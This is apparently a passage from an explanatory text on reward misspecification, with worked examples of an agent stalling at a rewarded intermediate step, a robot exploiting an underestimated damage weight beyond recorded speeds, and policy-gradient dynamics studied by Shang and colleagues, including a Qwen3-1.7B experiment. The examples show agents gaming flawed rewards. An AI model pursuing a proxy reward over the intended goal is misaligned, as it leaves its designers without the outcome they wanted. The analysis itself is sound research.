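The opposite mistake is to reward something that has no value in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that giving even a small reward to a step towards a goal can make an agent stay at that step forever. Suppose being at the goal is worth 1 per time step, but the best policy can be there only 4% of the time and spends another 10% at the intermediate step. If the reward wrongly gives 0.05 for the intermediate step, that policy averages 0.045 per time step, while waiting there scores 0.05. The agent therefore waits, and loses all of the 0.04 per time step in true reward that it could have earned. This loss is still within the standard bound of 0.1.

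### Features beyond the measured range

The standard bound requires B to cover every policy the agent might choose. A designer who measures B on recorded data may underestimate it, because optimisation can lead the agent to behaviour that the data don't contain.

The robot can drive at any speed x, with damage of x²/10. The recordings include speeds up to 5, so the longest recorded feature vector is (5, −2.5), which has length 5.6. The true damage weight is 1, but the designer estimates it as 0.25. With B = 5.6, the standard bound for a single choice of speed appears to be 8.4.

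Under the estimated weights, however, the best speed is 20. The true value there is −20, so the robot loses 22.5, almost three times the supposed bound. Its feature vector is (20, −40), with length 44.7, and the correct bound is 67.1. The robot's chosen speed is 5 divided by the estimated damage weight, so a lower estimate moves it further from the data. A reward can therefore look accurate on the data and still fail after an agent is trained on it, as in the earlier example of a language model's rare answer.

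The designer can make B valid again by limiting the robot's speed to 5, which in this example also removes the loss. Limiting the recorded damage to 2.5 in the reward would have the opposite effect, because the robot could then go faster without further penalty.

### Training that stops early

All these bounds compare the best policies under two sets of weights, but training may end far from either one. This is why, in the analysis of policy gradient training by Shang and colleagues, giving a mediocre output too low a reward can help. Their model has a score for each possible output, and a higher score makes the output more likely. In the simplest case, where learning about one output says nothing about the others, training changes each score at the rate

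probability of the output × (its reward − the current average reward)

The table uses the rewards from one of their simulations, with made-up starting probabilities. The last column shows the rates if the reward wrongly assigns −1 to the mediocre output.

| Output | Probability | True reward | Rate with true rewards | Rate with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1% | 1 | +0.016 | +0.020 |
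| Mediocre | 20% | 0.8 | +0.284 | −0.004 |
| Bad | 79% | −1 | −0.300 | −0.016 |

With the true rewards, the mediocre output's score rises about 17 times as fast as the best output's, because the model produces the mediocre output more often. Soon the model gives the mediocre output nearly every time, and the average reward is close to 0.8. The best output's score then rises very slowly, because its reward is only 0.2 above average and its probability is tiny. With the error in the rewards, only the best output's score rises.

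Shang and colleagues prove that if the best output starts with probability p, training on the true reward takes time of at least order p^(−14/13), while training on the reward with the error takes at most order 1/p. The gap grows without limit as p shrinks. Both rewards have the same best output, so an agent that fully optimised either one would lose nothing.

The same mechanism makes other errors harmful. If a common but bad output gets a middling reward, training may stall at that output, even though the reward still ranks the best output first. Learning a mediocre output may not hinder learning the best one if the two have features in common, but if their features point in opposite directions, the model may never reach the best one.

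The proofs assume a single prompt and exact gradients, but an experiment with Qwen3-1.7B showed the same effect. The model had to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave one point only for satisfying both. Fully optimising either reward would satisfy both constraints whenever possible. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model trained with partial credit sometimes learned only that one, while the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward could learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. In some other tests, partial credit succeeded where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

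These effects also make it hard to judge a learned reward before training. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 learned rewards, using another reward model as the true reward. They measured how well a reward's accuracy in ranking answers predicted the improvement from training on it. The predictions usually improved when the researchers ignored mistakes that are usually harmless, those in which the rejected answers scored below the model's average. Even then, the rank correlation stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative.
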